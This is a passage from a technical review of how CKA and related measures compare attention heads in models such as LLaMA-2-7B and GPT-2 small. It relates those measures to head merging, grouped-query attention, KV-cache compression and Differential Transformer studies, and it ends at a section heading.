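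This reading also fits the other findings. Lower scores in layer 0 would mean that heads there concentrate their weights on fewer dimensions, and higher scores for values would mean that value matrices spread their weights more evenly than key matrices do. The results would then not support the practical conclusion that value matrices can be compressed harder, because an even matrix uses nearly all of its dimensions.

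Some of the structure in the key maps could still be real. LLaMA encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of key dimensions, each pair at its own speed, so the dimensions of different key heads correspond. Two key heads with a high transposed score may rely on the same speeds, which affect whether the heads are sensitive to small or large distances between tokens. Value dimensions don't correspond in this way, because the output matrix can undo any rotation of the value matrix.

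This is an inference from the range of the scores. It would be easy to check, because LLaMA-2-7B's weights are available and the calculation requires no text. Including a shuffled baseline with the map would have removed the doubt, since shuffling the wrong way round leaves most scores nearly unchanged.

### The same score in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied linear CKA to the heads of three smaller models. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, in the most detail. The orientation is clear here because they print every step. They use ‖WᵢWⱼᵀ‖_F for matrices with one row per coordinate, which is the transposed version, and they center by subtracting the average of a head's 64 columns. That average has no fixed meaning for a value head, because rotating the head changes it.

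The scores were close to 1 in most cases and averaged 0.81 over all pairs of heads, counting queries, keys, values and outputs separately. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates and 64 dimensions per head, so unrelated random matrices would score about 768 / 832 = 0.92. The trained heads were on average less similar than that by this measure, so their high scores don't show strong similarity. If the heads were unrelated, an average of 0.81 would mean that a typical head uses about 52 of its 64 directions.

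Scores vary with depth much as they do in LLaMA-2-7B. Average scores within a layer were relatively low in the early layers, with a sharp drop in the second layer for queries, keys and outputs. From the middle layers on, they were above the overall average for all four kinds of matrix, except that the scores for outputs fell again towards the end. A few individual heads had extremely low scores, as expected of heads that concentrate their weights on a few dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave these heads for future work.

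A calculation known to be transposed produced a similar pattern in another model, which is the best available evidence on how to interpret the maps of LLaMA-2-7B. It isn't proof, because heads in the middle of a network could also be more alike in what they read, and only a score computed with the coordinates as rows would show that.

### What two similar weight matrices have in common

If the coordinates are used as rows, a score of exactly 1 would mean that WⱼWⱼᵀ is a multiple of WᵢWᵢᵀ, so that Wⱼ equals WᵢR up to a constant factor, for some rotation R. The second head's values would then be a rotated copy of the first head's values for every possible input, whereas a score of 1 on activations guarantees this only for the examples tested. The model could store one set of values for both heads and move the rotation into the second head's output matrix without changing what it computes. The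 same method works for keys if the rotation goes into the query matrix, although in LLaMA the rotation must also be compatible with the position encoding.

Lower scores guarantee much less. If the weights are equally large in all directions, a score of 0.9 means two heads share the equivalent of about 115 of their 128 directions. But if one direction dominates, two heads that share only that direction can score close to 1, as with activations.

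A low score is ambiguous too, because two heads that do the same thing can get one. Even with the coordinates as rows, CKA is sensitive to invertible changes other than rotations that leave a head's output the same. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* that comparing raw key or query weights isn't meaningful, because rotating a head's key and query matrices together leaves its attention unchanged. This objection applies only to the transposed version of CKA.

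O'Neill and colleagues therefore compare the products W_Q W_Kᵀ, in which such changes cancel. For each layer they build a table of cosines between the products of all its heads and summarize it with an effective rank,

exp(−Σ vᵢ log vᵢ),

where the vᵢ are the table's eigenvalues divided by their sum. The effective rank equals the number of heads if all the products are orthogonal, and 1 if they are all the same.

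In a 2.5-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves, with 18 heads per layer, the effective rank was 98.9% of its maximum. A layer would get about the same figure if every pair of heads had a cosine of 0.04. When they subtracted the average product first, as centering does, the figure fell to 94.0%. After that subtraction, 18 products can span at most 17 dimensions, or 94.4% of 18, so the lower figure isn't a sign of hidden redundancy.

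Their most useful comparison for judging weight CKA is with multi-query attention, in which all the heads of a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix. The weight CKA between any two of its key heads is therefore 1, and so is the redundancy of every layer. Yet the effective rank of the products was 86.2%, or 91.0% after centering, because each head kept its own queries.

Sharing the matrices made the model slightly worse on some measures and much worse on others. The multi-query model's test loss was 2.408, compared with 2.389 for the standard model. After further training on instructions, it solved 3.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing code, while the standard model solved 13.4%. Both models learned their weights from scratch, so the multi-query model had adapted to shared keys and values. We can't infer from these figures how a finished model such as LLaMA-2-7B would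 perform if sharing were imposed on it.

O'Neill and colleagues' results don't contradict the existence of clusters in LLaMA-2-7B, since they come from a different model and a stricter comparison. Two query-key products have a high cosine only if both the queries and the keys match, so heads could share much of what their keys read and still look almost independent. But the results do weaken the inference from similar key weights to similar function. Chen and colleagues make that inference when they suggest that heads in different clusters process different aspects of language, though their maps don't measure what any head does. *HydraHead* (2026) gives another reason for caution. On real inputs, it found at least one pair of heads with nearly orthogonal outputs in most layers of Qwen3-1.7B, although those layers could still contain many similar pairs.

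A high CKA score does not mean that two matrices can be averaged. Suppose one head has the value matrix W and the output matrix U, and another has −W and −U. The CKA of their value matrices is 1, and the two heads add the same vector to the residual stream whenever they have the same attention pattern, but the average of W and −W is zero.

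## Merging similar heads: what the CKA score predicts

If heads with a high weight CKA can replace one another, a model should lose little when they share one key matrix and one value matrix. Chen and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that using CKA to choose which heads shared matrices made almost no difference.

### The key-value cache and grouped-query attention

To generate each token, the processor has to read the whole key-value (KV) cache from memory. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, describe this reading as a severe bottleneck. The cache takes up

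2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × head dimension × bytes per number

for each token, where the 2 stands for keys and values. For LLaMA-2-7B, with two bytes per number, that is 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes. With 8 key-value heads per layer instead of 32, it would be a quarter of that.

Grouped-query attention, which Ainslie and colleagues introduced, is a compromise between separate keys and values for every head and the single shared set of multi-query attention. It divides the query heads into groups, and each group shares one key head and one value head. To convert a finished model, they average the key matrices in each group, do the same with the value matrices, and then train the model for another 5% of its original training steps. They tried this on T5 XXL, a Google model that reads one text and writes another:

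| Model | Key-value heads | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large | All | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| T5 XXL | All | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5 XXL, grouped-query | 8 | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| T5 XXL, multi-query | 1 | 0.24 | 46.6 |

The scores are averages over summarization, translation and question answering. Grouping made the large model more than five times as fast with almost no loss in quality. Averaging the original heads gave the best results, followed by keeping one of them, then starting from random weights. The grouped model worked reasonably well before the extra training, while the multi-query model did not.

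*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls grouped-query attention "all but ubiquitous" in modern open source models. The usual way to convert a model to it is to group neighboring heads, so that heads 0 to 3 form one group, heads 4 to 7 the next, and so on. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect neighbors to be similar. Grouping similar heads instead is an obvious improvement to try.

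### Decoupled-Head Attention

Chen and colleagues designed Decoupled-Head Attention to reduce the compute needed to convert existing models. "Decoupled" means that keys and values are grouped separately, so two heads may share a key matrix but not a value matrix. The number of groups can also vary by layer.

A preliminary test blended the weights of heads 0 to 3, which happen to be the four heads that ordinary grouping would group first when reducing 32 heads to 8. A test on four heads can show whether blending is feasible, but not whether a higher CKA score makes it work better.

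The conversion has three stages:

1. **Search.** The method decides which heads to group and how many key and value heads each layer keeps. It bases the groups on a fusion loss, which measures how far heads still are from sharing one matrix.
2. **Fusion.** It replaces each head's matrix with a weighted sum of the matrices in its group. Training gradually adjusts these sums until all heads in a group use the same one.
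3. **Continued training.** The model keeps one matrix per group and trains further on ordinary text.

The similarity maps therefore motivated the method, but the method does not use CKA to choose which heads to group. It groups heads that training can easily bring together, a criterion closer to what merging requires than a similarity score is.

In the conference version of the paper, the model retains 96.1% of the original's performance with 75% less cache, after further training on 0.25% of the original training budget. The abstract of Chen and colleagues' earlier version gave 97.6%, but that figure matches a model that kept half of its heads and averaged 65.8, compared with 67.4 for the original. Chen and colleagues also report an advantage over grouped-query attention of up to 13.93% after 0.01% of the original budget and 5% after 0.05%, so a better starting point evidently matters most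 when there is little further training.

### Grouping heads by CKA

The appendix contains the comparison that bears most directly on CKA. Three 7-billion-parameter models each kept 25% of their key and value heads and trained on 5 billion tokens:

| Method | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grouping | 60.3 | 7.54 |
| Grouping by CKA | 60.4 | 7.51 |
| Decoupled-Head Attention | 62.4 | 7.29 |

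Grouping by CKA achieved about 5% of the learned method's gain in accuracy and 12% of its gain in perplexity. Gains this small could easily come from chance variation in training.

The size of the learned method's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 60.3 for the model with ordinary grouping here, but 62.1 elsewhere in the paper after the same amount of training. They may have used a different set of tests, but either way, scores from different tables in the paper aren't safe to compare. Within this comparison, the learned method also leads on perplexity.

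Chen and colleagues attribute their method's strength to fusing heads step by step, which they say preserves more of what the original model had learned. That is plausible, but the learned method also chose different groups, separated keys from values and varied the number of heads between layers. The three runs can't show how much each factor contributed. A fourth run that fused the CKA-based groups step by step would have helped separate the effect of the groups from that of the fusion.

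The groups may also have come from the transposed version of weight CKA, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the version with the coordinates as rows. However, there is a reason to expect disappointing results from either version.

### Why averaging needs more than a high score

CKA ignores rotations within a head, but they change the result of averaging, so W and −W can have a CKA score of 1 and still average to zero. This could explain why grouping by CKA gave poor results, although the experiment doesn't show that rotations were the cause.

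We can calculate how much an average loses. Take D matrices of equal Frobenius norm and treat each one as a long list of numbers. Let c be the average cosine between two of these lists. If the mean of the matrices replaces all of them, the average squared error, as a share of each matrix's squared norm, is

(1 − 1/D)(1 − c).

The cosine between Wᵢ and Wⱼ depends on tr(WᵢᵀWⱼ), the sum of the dot products of columns in the same position. The numerator of CKA, ‖WᵢᵀWⱼ‖²_F, is the sum of the squared dot products of all pairs of columns. Reordering the columns of one matrix or flipping their signs therefore leaves CKA unchanged, but can greatly change the average of the two matrices.

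For a pair of heads in LLaMA-2-7B, with the coordinates as rows, the possibilities include:

| Second head | CKA with W | Cosine with W | Error from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| W after a quarter turn in each pair of dimensions | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| −W | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Unrelated random matrix | about 0.03 | about 0 | about 50% |

Averaging a head with a rotated copy of itself can thus do as much damage as averaging it with an unrelated head, but the damage is easier to repair. If the second head is WR, the average is W(I + R)/2, which usually still reads all the directions that W reads. If R rotates a plane by an angle θ, averaging scales vectors in that plane by cos(θ/2), so only directions that R rotates by nearly 180° almost disappear. Further training can adapt the query and output matrices to the new coordinates, which may be one reason ordinary grouping works as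 well as it does.

Training can start from a better position if someone removes the rotation first. The rotation R that brings WⱼR closest to Wᵢ is the solution of the orthogonal Procrustes problem. We write WⱼᵀWᵢ as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σₖ. The best rotation is then UVᵀ, and it raises the cosine to

Σσₖ / (‖Wᵢ‖_F ‖Wⱼ‖_F).

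The numerator of CKA is Σσₖ², computed from the same singular values. CKA therefore indicates how similar two heads could become after alignment, but not how similar they are beforehand. If both heads have equally large weights in all directions, the cosine after alignment is at least as high as the CKA score. With a score of 0.9, averaging the aligned pair then gives an error of at most 5%.

### Aligning heads before averaging them

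In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of alignment on LLaMA-2-7B. They ran 262,144 tokens through the model, recorded each head's keys and values, and calculated the average cosine between each pair of heads in a layer. Nearly all pairs were close to orthogonal. By the formula above, averaging four such heads would give an error of about 75%.

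We would expect a cosine near zero from unrelated heads, but also from similar heads that use different coordinates. Jin and colleagues helped to tell these cases apart by rotating the heads to align them, which raised the cosines considerably. Some of that rise may be superficial, because their calculation doesn't subtract each head's average key or value, and a rotation can line up two averages even if the heads respond differently to individual tokens.

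The alignment itself doesn't change what the model computes, because the output and query matrices compensate for the rotations. For keys, however, LLaMA's position encoding allows rotations only within each pair of dimensions. The rotation of a 128-dimensional key head therefore has 64 adjustable angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation of a value head.

After aligning the heads of each group, Jin and colleagues created a shared matrix by averaging them. During training, they gradually moved each head from its own matrix W to the shared matrix W̃, using

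zW + (1 − z)W̃

with z falling from 1 to 0. The converted model also learned to imitate a version of the original that they had fine-tuned on the same tasks.

The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuned original scored 85.48. Both columns with alignment use the version that minimizes the distance between heads:

| Key-value heads kept, of 32 | Neighbors, not aligned | Neighbors, aligned | Grouped by similarity of values, aligned |
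|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.60 | 86.16 | 86.35 |
| 8 | 81.65 | 84.54 | 84.42 |
| 4 | 77.03 | 81.77 | 82.36 |

Alignment alone raised accuracy by 1.6 points with 16 heads, 2.9 with 8 and 4.7 with 4. Choosing better groups then changed it by between −0.1 and 0.6 points. The pattern was similar in the smaller Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. With 4 key-value heads, alignment raised its accuracy from 59.55 to 65.33, and grouping heads by the similarity of their values raised it to 65.66.

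These results support the view that averaging is harmful in large part because the heads' coordinates don't match. They also suggest that rotations don't fully explain why grouping by CKA failed. Jin and colleagues measured similarity after alignment, so their grouping, like CKA, ignored rotations of the values, and the heads they averaged were already aligned. Even so, the choice of groups mattered little. Perhaps few heads in a layer are much more alike than the rest, or further training removes most of the difference between groupings.

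One of the 18 aligned conversions of LLaMA-2-7B did worse than its unaligned counterpart. It kept eight heads, grouped them by the cosine similarity of their values, and scored 80.32 instead of 81.65. Jin and colleagues suspect that errors from the transformation accumulated where grouping didn't help. The comparison with the original model also favors the conversions, which trained for 5 to 15 passes through the data while the original had two. This is probably why some models with 16 heads beat the original. All the accuracy figures come from the same question datasets as the training data, so they don't show how well the converted models kept their more general abilities.

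*Optimised Grouped-Query Attention Mechanism for Transformers* (2024) also found it useful to compare what heads compute. In its search for good groups of key and value heads, cosine similarity between activations was a better guide than the difference between weights. Unlike CKA, both measures depend on a head's coordinates, as averaging does. Activations have the further advantage of reflecting which inputs are common in practice.

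### Rotation symmetry between models

The same problem arises when people average entire models. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rotation symmetry" to mean that a head's weights can be rotated without changing its output. Among the invertible changes that Li and Shen describe, rotations are convenient because the best rotation has an exact formula.

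Queries and keys have to share a rotation, so it must suit both. For corresponding heads in models 1 and 2, and leaving out constant offsets, Zhang and colleagues calculate the singular value decomposition

W_Q1ᵀW_Q2 + W_K1ᵀW_K2 = UΣVᵀ

and rotate the first model's queries and keys by UVᵀ. They treat values and outputs in the same way. Rotating the heads brought two vision transformers closer together than methods that only reorder neurons.

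Better alignment didn't always produce a useful model. Averaging the two vision transformers gave 7.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and rotating them first raised that to 10.22%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the best of the other merging methods, accuracy rose only from 32.08% to 32.50%.

Results for language models were mixed. Zhang and colleagues merged models that recognize names of people, places and organizations in text. Matching before plain averaging raised DeBERTa-Large's score from 27.54 to 31.31 on the kinds of text used in training and from 10.80 to 23.30 on other text, but it made practically no difference for RoBERTa. The models they merged were fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, so their heads started with the same coordinates and may not have needed much rotation. Heads within one model don't start with shared coordinates, which would explain why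 Jin and colleagues saw more consistent gains.

Ferret, the method in *Procrustes Analysis for Improving Language Model Merging*, also aligns fine-tuned copies of a model before merging them. It could improve on existing merging methods on nine language-understanding tasks and three name-recognition tasks.

### Compressing similar heads together

Grouping by CKA does help when the heads in a group don't have to share one matrix. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReCalKV*, group key heads in fours, starting with the pairs that have the highest CKA. They place the four key matrices side by side in one wide matrix and approximate it with a product of two smaller ones:

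[W₁, W₂, W₃, W₄] ≈ LR

For each token, the cache stores only the short vector xL, where x is the token's input to the layer. Multiplying this vector by R gives approximate keys for all four heads, each in that head's own coordinates.

This approach suits CKA for a mathematical reason that Yan and colleagues don't discuss. How well a given number of stored values can approximate the wide matrix depends only on the sum

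W₁W₁ᵀ + W₂W₂ᵀ + W₃W₃ᵀ + W₄W₄ᵀ.

Rotating a head leaves its term unchanged. Uncentered CKA compares these same terms when the coordinates are the rows. If all four heads had a CKA of 1 with one another, 128 numbers per token could replace the usual 512 without loss, even if the average of the four matrices were zero. If the four heads instead read unrelated directions with equal weight, 128 numbers would capture only about a quarter of the total.

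Yan and colleagues tested the effect of the grouping on LLaMA-2-7B with the cache compressed by 80%. Neither of the compressed versions below includes the adjustment of the value matrices that their full method adds:

| | Original model | Neighbors grouped | Grouped by CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.47 | 9.34 | 9.01 |
| Accuracy on six sets of questions | 64.99 | 49.01 | 52.33 |
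| Accuracy on eight tasks with long texts | 44.52 | 9.01 | 12.44 |

Grouping heads by CKA improved all three scores, including gains of 3.3 points on the questions and 3.4 on the long texts. The compressed models were still far worse than the original, and the test covered only one model at one level of compression. But it shows that CKA can help in choosing which heads to compress together, even though it worked poorly for choosing which heads to average.

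Yan and colleagues also disagree with Chen and colleagues' suggestion, based on similarity maps, that values can be compressed more than keys. They used Fisher information to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its weights, and found the predictions much more sensitive to changes in the value matrices than to changes in the key matrices. They therefore take more care to preserve accuracy when compressing values. A CKA map measures how similar heads are, but not how important their computations are.

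## Comparing what heads output: the Differential Transformer study

Comparing what heads output on real text takes into account the text a head processes and the tokens it attends to, both of which weight comparisons leave out. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) used CKA to compare outputs and find out why a new kind of attention works well, in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*. They concluded that its heads duplicate one another less than ordinary heads do.

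### Subtracting one attention pattern from another

A head's attention pattern is the table of weights that softmax produces, with one row for each receiving token and one column for each token it can draw on. In the design that *Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced, each head computes two patterns, A₁ and A₂, from separate queries and keys. Its output is

(A₁ − λA₂)V,

where V holds the values and λ is a learned number. The idea is that both patterns waste some attention on irrelevant tokens, and that the subtraction cancels it, much as noise-canceling headphones remove a hum. Suppose A₁ gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A₂ gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. With λ at 0.8, the result is 0.26, −0.02 and −0.04, so the first token dominates.

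Differential Transformers needed about 65% of the parameters or training tokens of ordinary transformers to predict text equally well. They have half as many heads, with values twice as wide, to keep the model size the same. The 3-billion-parameter version has 12 heads per layer instead of 24.

### Lower similarity between heads

The original model's weights were not public, so Kong and colleagues trained their own differential model, with 0.4 billion parameters, on about 30 billion tokens. To compare its heads with those of an ordinary transformer, they measured the cosine distance between attention patterns and the CKA between "value-projected head features", presumably the vectors that each head computes before its output matrix W_O. On both measures, the differential model's heads were less alike than the ordinary transformer's. The CKA results are heatmaps without average scores, so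 the size of that difference is hard to judge.

The difference in patterns comes partly from the subtraction itself. Ordinary attention weights are never negative, so any two heads that spread their attention over the same tokens have a fairly high cosine similarity. Subtraction allows negative weights and cancels much of the attention that all heads give to the same few tokens, which lowers the cosine similarity even if the heads are no more specialized.

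Kong and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer with half as many heads, each twice as wide, to test whether having fewer, wider heads could explain the result. Its patterns were still much more alike than those of the differential model, so the number of heads doesn't explain the difference in patterns. But they didn't report CKA for this control, so it doesn't show why the outputs were less similar.

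### How the inputs affect the score

Heads in the same layer all receive the same inputs, which can make their outputs similar whatever their weights are. To see how, let X hold the centered inputs, with one row for each of n tokens, and let Σ = XᵀX/n be their covariance matrix. Head i computes the values XWᵢ. The numerator of CKA for heads i and j is then

‖(XWᵢ)ᵀXWⱼ‖²_F = ‖WᵢᵀXᵀXWⱼ‖²_F = n²‖WᵢᵀΣWⱼ‖²_F.

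The same step gives a factor of n² in the denominator, which cancels, leaving

CKA(XWᵢ, XWⱼ) = ‖WᵢᵀΣWⱼ‖²_F / (‖WᵢᵀΣWᵢ‖_F · ‖WⱼᵀΣWⱼ‖_F).

If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, it cancels out and leaves uncentered weight CKA, the formula that Chen and colleagues printed for LLaMA-2-7B. The two scores agree for all possible heads only in this case. With any other Σ, some pair of perpendicular weight vectors produces correlated values, even though the pair scores 0 on weights.

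Suppose the stream has three coordinates and each head has a single dimension, with weights w₁ = (1, 1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 0, 1). The heads share only the first coordinate, and their weight CKA is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 on real text and the others have a variance of 1, the score for their values is 100² / (101 × 101) = 0.98. The opposite can happen too:

| Weights of the two heads | Variances of the coordinates | Weight CKA | CKA of values |
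|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | 100, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) | 0.01, 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

In the second row, both heads put most of their weight on a coordinate that hardly varies, so the shared weight has little effect on what they compute.

The formula also allows a compromise between comparing weights and comparing values. Multiplying each weight matrix by the square root of Σ before calculating weight CKA gives exactly the same score as comparing the values. A researcher then needs text only to estimate Σ, once per layer, and can compare all the heads without storing their activations.

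Real covariance matrices can be far from the identity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found one or two dominant components in Qwen2.5-1.5B and the GPT-2 models. But heads usually receive the residual stream after normalization, which can shrink such components considerably, so Σ should be computed from the normalized inputs.

The same formula gives a baseline for heads with unrelated random weights. Let each head have p dimensions. The p² entries of WᵢᵀΣWⱼ have squares that average tr(Σ²). Most entries of WᵢᵀΣWᵢ do too, but the squares of its p diagonal entries average about tr(Σ)². The expected score is therefore about

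p² tr(Σ²) / (p² tr(Σ²) + p tr(Σ)²) = p / (p + γ),

where γ = tr(Σ)² / tr(Σ²) is the participation ratio of the inputs, roughly the number of directions along which they vary. With 128 dimensions per head and 4,096 equally important input directions, the baseline is 0.03, the same as for weight CKA. If the inputs mainly use 100 directions, it is 0.56. More text doesn't lower this baseline, because it comes from the shared inputs and not from a small sample.

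This suggests another explanation for Kong and colleagues' result. *Differential Transformer* reports that the design reduces extreme activations, which would tend to raise γ and so lower the CKA between heads. Doubling the width of the heads has the opposite effect, but a large enough change in the inputs would outweigh it:

| Dimensions per head, p | Input directions used, γ | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
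| 128 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

The differential heads could therefore be less similar because their inputs vary more, even if the heads have not learned more distinct functions. Recomputing CKA in both models with random value matrices would show how much of the difference comes from the inputs.

So far this covers only the values, before the head combines them across tokens. If Aᵢ is the attention pattern of head i, its output before W_O is AᵢXWᵢ. Let Zᵢ be AᵢX after centering, and let Σᵢⱼ = ZᵢᵀZⱼ/n. The score becomes

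‖WᵢᵀΣᵢⱼWⱼ‖²_F / (‖WᵢᵀΣᵢᵢWᵢ‖_F · ‖WⱼᵀΣⱼⱼWⱼ‖_F).

Two heads with identical value matrices can now score close to 0. For example, if one head copies the current token and the other copies the previous one, their outputs on a long text with shuffled words are almost uncorrelated. To compare what the heads add to the residual stream, we replace each value matrix in the formula with the product W_V W_O.

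### Adapting pretrained models

Kong and colleagues also developed a method, DEX, that gives existing models some of the benefits of differential attention. It leaves the attention pattern as a single softmax and changes the head's output O to

O′ = O − λOW_D,

where W_D is a new learned matrix. They applied this to half of the heads in each layer, with the best results when they chose those whose attention was most spread out. They also retrained the key, value and output matrices, using 887 million tokens. CKA between heads fell after the adaptation, both in pretrained Llama models and in their own small transformer, where the scores came to resemble those of the differential model.

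This drop is doubtful evidence that the heads became less redundant. The model multiplies the new output, O(I − λW_D), by W_O. Merging the two multiplications into a new output matrix, (I − λW_D)W_O, gives an ordinary transformer that computes exactly the same thing. But CKA between the heads can differ between these two versions, because it changes when I − λW_D stretches a head's output unevenly.

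If two heads output the same two uncorrelated features, u and v, with equal variance, their CKA is 1. If DEX then shrinks v to a tenth of its size in one head and u to a tenth in the other, CKA falls to 0.02, although both heads still carry both features and their output matrices (W_O) can restore the original sizes. Kong and colleagues also retrained the keys and values, so the heads may have changed in more substantial ways too. Comparing the outputs after W_O would avoid confusing such changes with rescaling.

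The gains in accuracy don't settle the matter either. DEX raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 tests from 60.2 to 64.2, compared with 61.5 for full fine-tuning on the same data. But 2.4 of those 4 points come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to, where accuracy rose from 37.5% to 63.5%. All four small models in the paper score exactly 36.5% on this test, the score they would get by giving the same answer to every yes-or-no question. Always giving the opposite answer would score 63.5%, so DEX may only have changed which answer the model favors. Accuracy at retrieving facts from long texts also rose, from 66.9% to 78.3%. This is better evidence that DEX helps, but it doesn't show that less similar heads are the reason.

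### Comparing attention patterns alone

Before researchers used CKA on heads, they often compared only the attention patterns. This avoids the matching problem because the rows and columns of every pattern are tokens, whatever coordinates a head uses for its queries and keys. In *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues measured how much attention two heads give to the same tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. They matched each head in a 24-layer BERT model with the most similar head in the layer below. The best matches scored about 0.8 and the worst below 0.5. Models trained on random data had less similar patterns, so the similarity came at least partly from learning natural language.

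In the Reuse Transformer, some heads copy their attention patterns from the layer below but compute their own values. When all heads in 6 of 12 layers did this, BERT's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 85.32% to 85.27%. A vision transformer's accuracy at classifying images fell more, from 84.51% to 83.55%, even though its patterns had been more alike than BERT's. These models shared patterns from the start of pretraining, so the results don't show that heads in an already trained model could exchange patterns.

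Similar patterns can also produce very different outputs. A head's output is a weighted sum of transformed token vectors, so a token with a large weight contributes little if its vector is small. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this in BERT with the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. The separator receives a lot of attention, but its vector tends to shrink as that attention grows (rank correlation −0.69). Suppose two heads each give 90% of their attention to the separator and 10% to different words. Their patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but if the separator's vector is close to zero, their outputs may have nothing in common.

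Conversely, different patterns can produce the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* for texts with more tokens than a head has dimensions. With 128 tokens and 64-dimensional values, a row of attention weights can change in at least 63 independent ways without changing the output or the sum of the weights. Small enough changes also keep all the weights positive. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) confirms that this is a problem for longer texts. Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the pattern that doesn't affect the output, which would also make comparisons between patterns more meaningful.

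Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) still compared attention patterns in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, which matched heads across language models with different starting weights. They used cosine similarity because CKA and related scores "can be misleading" in such comparisons. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. It also fell sharply as they lengthened the texts from 5 to 50 tokens.

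Some of the effect of text length comes from the measure itself, which makes even very different heads look more alike on short texts. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend to just one token and the next few to only a handful. A head that attends only to the current token and one that averages all available tokens have a cosine of 0.68 on a 5-token text and 0.30 on a 50-token text.

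Bali and colleagues used CKA for the residual stream and concluded that the stream is more stable across models than the heads are. But they measured the heads by the cosine similarity between attention patterns, and the two scales aren't comparable. A few outliers or dominant directions in the stream could also raise its CKA. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs after W_O would have made the comparison fairer.

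### Similar heads that are not interchangeable

The best comparison depends on the purpose:

| What to compare | Needs text | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Yes | Finding heads that attend to the same tokens |
| Value or key weights | No | Finding heads whose values or keys a model could compress together |
| Outputs after W_O | Yes | Finding heads that add similar information to the stream |

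Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that comparisons that require input text depend on which texts are chosen. This can be an advantage for a model with a specific job, because the comparison can use texts relevant to that job.

Two heads with similar weights or similar outputs may still not be interchangeable, as differential attention illustrates. In *Differential Transformer V2*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) note that two ordinary heads could in principle perform the subtraction if they had the same keys and values but opposite output matrices, U and −U. They doubt that training would easily find this solution, which is one reason to build the subtraction into the design.

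Kong and colleagues found that the two patterns inside a differential head are very similar overall and differ most on the tokens that receive the most attention. Two ordinary heads that worked this way would have a weight CKA of 1 for both keys and values, and probably similar outputs. CKA ignores sign, so the opposite signs of U and −U wouldn't lower the score. Yet the useful signal is the small difference between the two heads. Removing one head would leave the other's noise in the stream, and replacing one head's queries with the other's would make the two cancel completely.

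## Testing CKA against known head functions in GPT-2 small

A measure of similarity between heads is easier to judge when the heads' functions are already known, and researchers know an unusual amount about the heads of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Yamagiwa and colleagues used this knowledge to test linear CKA and four other measures that need only a model's weights. They used the transposed version of CKA, which compares the dimensions inside two heads instead of what the heads read from the residual stream. This choice affects how to interpret all of the CKA results.

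### Heads that identify the indirect object

Most of the labels come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies a task called indirect object identification. The model is given prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

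Wang and colleagues intervened on the model's internal activations to see which heads affected the answer, and traced the behavior to 26 heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this on, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Yamagiwa and colleagues revised the list and ended up with 36 labeled heads out of 144:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
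|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 10 | attend to the token just before the current one |
| Duplicate token | 3 | attend to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | 6 | attend to the token that followed an earlier copy |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | copy a name to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | take over if the name movers stop working |
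| Negative name mover | 2 | make the name they attend to less likely |

Twelve of the 36 labels are new and come from a test separate from the task. Yamagiwa and colleagues fed the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100, and measured how closely each head's attention matched the first three descriptions. They then gave the previous token or induction label to any unlabeled head among the ten best matches for that class. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since the best previous token head scored 0.99 and the tenth only 0.33.

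*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) picked five induction heads in GPT-2 by a similar method, and all five are among the six here. The sixth had a score of 0.43, while the others had at least 0.85. When that study disabled the top five induction heads in each of several models, the models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of what they gain from seeing a passage repeated. Other heads evidently perform some of the same function, so an unlabeled head may still have it.

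### Five ways to compare the weights

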